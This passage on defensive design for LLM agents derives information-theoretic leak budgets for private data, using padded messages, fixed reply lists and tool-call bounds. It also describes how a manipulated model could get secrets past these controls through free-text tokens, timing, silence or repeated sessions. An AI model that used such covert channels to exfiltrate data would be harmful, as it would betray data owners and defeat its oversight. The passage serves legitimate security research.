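A leak budget caps how much information can leak, and enforcing it doesn't require interpreting messages. If a component can receive only one of N possible messages, the message carries at most log₂ N bits about any secret, however the sender chooses it.

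Eisenach and colleagues describe a project with private source code where a private agent can read the code but has no internet access, and a researcher agent can search the internet but can't see the code. The private agent sends the researcher questions, such as a request for recent work on a certain method. If the private agent pads everything it sends to a total of k bytes, and the two agents have no other connection, the researcher can reveal at most 8k bits about the code. For a single 100-byte question, the limit is 800 bits, even if the researcher then visits thousands of websites. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about the secret it was based on.

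They also propose a running account for each kind of private data:

leak ≤ min(bytes that entered the agent, bytes that the agent sent out)

If an agent reads 64 bytes of payroll data and sends two 50-byte requests, it can't have leaked more than 64 bytes of that data, even though it sent 100. If it reads 10,000 bytes and sends one 50-byte request, the limit is 50 bytes. The software would count the full length of each outgoing message against every kind of private data the agent has read, because any byte could encode any of it. When an agent saves a file, the software would link the file's count to a fingerprint of its contents, so that the count would still apply if another agent read the file.

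This account is only a design. The current version of L3M controls which connections exist but doesn't measure how much information passes through them.

An agent leaks least when its message is only a choice from a fixed list. Suppose a private agent knows a patient's medical history and a public agent finds 256 clinics. The private agent replies with the number of one clinic, which carries at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits, however much of the history it read. The limit holds only if the public agent compiled the list without the private agent's help, because the text of any entry the private agent wrote would also count toward the leak.

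Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, derives a similar limit for tool calls. If software lets an agent use D declared capabilities and refuses everything else, each call has D + 1 possible outcomes and carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits. With ten capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits. But this counts only which capability the agent names, and the search terms in a web search, for example, can carry far more.

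Small limits add up. The table shows how many replies it would take to carry a 128-bit access key:

| Form of the reply | Most it can carry | Replies needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 128 |
| One of 4 fixed replies | 2 bits | 64 |
| One of 256 fixed replies | 8 bits | 16 |
| 200 tokens of free text | about 3,300 bits | 1 |

The last row is calculated for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Ordinary text carries much less per token because it has to make sense. But a manipulated model might write nonsense, so a guarantee has to allow for the full 16.6 bits.

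A limit of two bits per reply is therefore not enough. The limit must cover the whole session, and preferably every session until the owner changes the key, because an attacker could start a new conversation. A total limit of 20 bits would allow ten four-way replies and leave at least 108 bits of a random 128-bit key unknown. It would not protect a four-digit PIN, which holds only 13.3 bits and could leak completely in seven replies.

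A cap on the number of possible messages also limits the risk Smith raised, that an observer can have a good chance of learning the whole secret even when the average leak is small. Seeing one of N possible messages multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try by at most N. After seeing 20 bits, an observer's chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in one try is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁸.

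The number of bits leaked doesn't measure harm, however. If the private agent picks a cancer clinic from a list of four, it sends only two bits, but anyone who sees the choice can guess the diagnosis. Bit budgets work best for long random secrets, where a few bits are useless without the rest.

### What the limits leave out

These calculations count only the messages the designer has thought of. If a component can choose one of four replies and also send it after any of eight distinguishable delays, it has 32 options and can convey five bits instead of two. Even without the delays, being able to stay silent raises the number of options from four to five, and the limit from two bits to about 2.3.

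A designer can close these gaps by having the software send one message of fixed size at fixed times, including a dummy message when there is nothing to send. The budget should also run out after a set number of messages, whatever they contain, because otherwise the moment when the agent stops answering could leak information. Even then, an attacker could use up the budget and leave the real user without service.

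Wrong labels are harder to fix. In the FIDES experiments, the researchers treated only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. The opposite mistake is worse, because software that labels a private file as public will let it through without counting it against the budget. L3M's proposed account would treat outside data as private unless a rule labels it, which is safer but would use up budgets quickly. SPA also depends on the person who deploys it to write a correct policy for every tool.

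### Matching a design to an observer

In open-ended chat, no practical leakage budget can protect a system prompt, because one free-form reply could carry thousands of bits. Labels don't help much, since the replies have to follow the prompt. The only dependable measure there is to keep secrets out of the context. A leakage budget can work for a narrow service. If a bank's assistant can only pick one of 50 approved answers, each answer reveals at most about 5.6 bits, and the bank can limit the number of questions.

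Labels and variables are most useful against an attacker who writes a web page or email that an agent reads. They let the agent handle the text while ordinary software controls where private data can go. If the agent doesn't need to send anything after reading the text, a fence is simpler and less likely to fail because of a wrong label. If the agent has to reply using private data, somebody must approve the release or the designer must limit the agent to a short list of possible replies.

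Budgets suit a sandboxed component best because the designer controls both ends of the connection. A component that sorts support tickets, for example, can receive a category number instead of the customer's message.

None of these designs stops a co-tenant or network eavesdropper, who doesn't need to read the messages that labels and budgets control. Protecting against them requires separate caches and replies that are padded and batched.
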